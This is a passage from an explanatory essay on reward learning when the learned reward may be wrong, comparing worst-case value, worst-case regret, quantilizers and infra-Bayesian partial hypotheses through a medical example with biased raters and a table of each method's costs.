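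They attribute the difference to how the two methods treat the learned ranking. The worst-case value method penalizes a system for relying on any one answer, including the one the reward model ranks highest. They prove that if the learned reward ranks the answers correctly, minimizing worst-case regret gives at least as much true value as the value method. But a systematic error can reverse the ranking, as in the medical example. If A is really better by 1 unit, the regret method loses 0.67 units on average and the value method only 0.5.

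The experiment also gave the new method information that developers wouldn't normally have. Wang and colleagues compared the two reward models on a small set of prompts to estimate how large an error to allow, and used the second model to tune other settings. With real people, developers would need some measure of true value to do this. If they used more ratings from the same biased raters, they would conclude the error was small.

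The ideal versions of both methods also don't account for how rare an answer is under the base policy. On Gans's three answers, worst-case value achieves a true quality of at most 0.65 and worst-case regret at most 0.63, both below the base policy's 0.743, because they give the rare bad answer at least a third of the time. The training algorithm is probably less affected, since it uses only answers the current system produces.

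### Hypotheses that describe only part of a person

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed a more general theory of learning without realizability, called infra-Bayesianism. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over what the learner might observe, rather than the single distribution of an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, so it can leave some matters entirely open. For example, suppose every second digit in a stream is 0 and the others come from a process too complex for the learner to represent. An ordinary Bayesian learner still has to assign probabilities to the other digits, but an infra-Bayesian learner can use the set of all distributions in which every second digit is 0.

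The agent judges a policy by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set. It can hold several such sets as hypotheses and learn which of them fit. The theory aims to guarantee that if the true world belongs to one of the sets, and the agent can learn about it without making irreversible mistakes, then in the long run the agent does about as well as it could guarantee if it knew that set from the start. The agent therefore needs only a true partial description of the world among its hypotheses, not an exact one.

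Updating is harder than in ordinary Bayesian learning. If the agent only conditions each distribution on what it has seen, it may abandon a plan that was best from the start. Kosoy and Appel prevent this by having the agent also track how much probability each distribution gave to the observations, and how well the plan would have done if events had gone differently.

This seems well suited to modelling people, because we often know something reliable about them without a full theory. A hypothesis might be that when two answers sound equally confident, people pick the more accurate one at least 60% of the time, with no prediction about other comparisons. A learner with this hypothesis would draw no conclusion from people's preference for the confident answer B, but it could still learn from comparisons between equally confident answers that people value accuracy. A Bradley-Terry learner has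 to interpret every choice by the same formula.

However, the hypothesis works only because it already connects people's choices to what is good for them. Without that connection, a set of distributions over behaviour makes no progress on the problem of identifying values that Armstrong and Mindermann described. For example, Sam picks salad at noon and cake at midnight. If a machine puts all four accounts of him in one set and chooses the food with the best worst-case reward, it serves cake at noon, because cake is worth 0 on every account while salad could be worth −1. At midnight it serves salad, for the same reason. It does the opposite of what Sam does both times, only because of where zero lies on each reward scale, which his behaviour can't determine. Minimizing worst-case regret avoids that dependence, but then the machine can do no better than toss a coin.

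Caution is therefore useful only if the set excludes some accounts of Sam, and something other than his behaviour must justify excluding them. A set that is too large makes the agent too cautious or its choices arbitrary, while one that is too small can leave out the truth, as an ordinary model does. Infra-Bayesianism lets developers state partial knowledge about people, but they still have to supply that knowledge.

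### What each remedy costs

The medical example allows a direct comparison. Suppose again that the learned reward puts B half a unit above A. Either the raters are biased and A is better by 1 unit, or they are right and B is better by half a unit. The base policy gives B 20% of the time, and the pessimistic methods allow a total error of 1.5 units. For the partial hypothesis, suppose comparisons between equally confident answers favour accuracy.

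| Method | How often it gives B | Loss if raters are biased | Loss if raters are right | What developers must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the base policy | 20% | 0.20 | 0.40 | The base policy is good enough |
| Optimize fully | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | The learned reward ranks answers correctly |
| Optimize fully unless the fit is poor | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | Serious errors show up as poor fit |
| Quantilizer, top half | 40% | 0.40 | 0.30 | The base policy rarely does serious harm |
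| Best worst-case value | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | How large the error could be |
| Least worst-case regret | 67% | 0.67 | 0.17 | How large the error could be |
| Partial hypothesis that ignores tone | 0% | 0 | 0.50 | Which of people's choices to trust |

With only two answers, the methods differ only in how often they give B, so reducing the loss in one case increases it in the other. The trade-off is less strict with more answers. In Gans's example, a moderate quantilizer beat both the base policy and full optimization, because the learned reward was right about A and B and wrong only about a rare answer.

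The kinds of knowledge in the last column also differ in how easily developers can get them. They can't measure the size of the error without some access to true value. To know which choices to trust, they need a theory of human bias, though perhaps only a partial one. The safety of the base policy is probably the easiest to check, because developers can watch what it does before they optimize anything, but ruling out rare disasters takes many observations. To be 95% confident that the base policy causes a disaster less than once in a million actions, they would need to observe about three million actions without one. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then guarantee only that disasters happen less than once in 100,000 actions.
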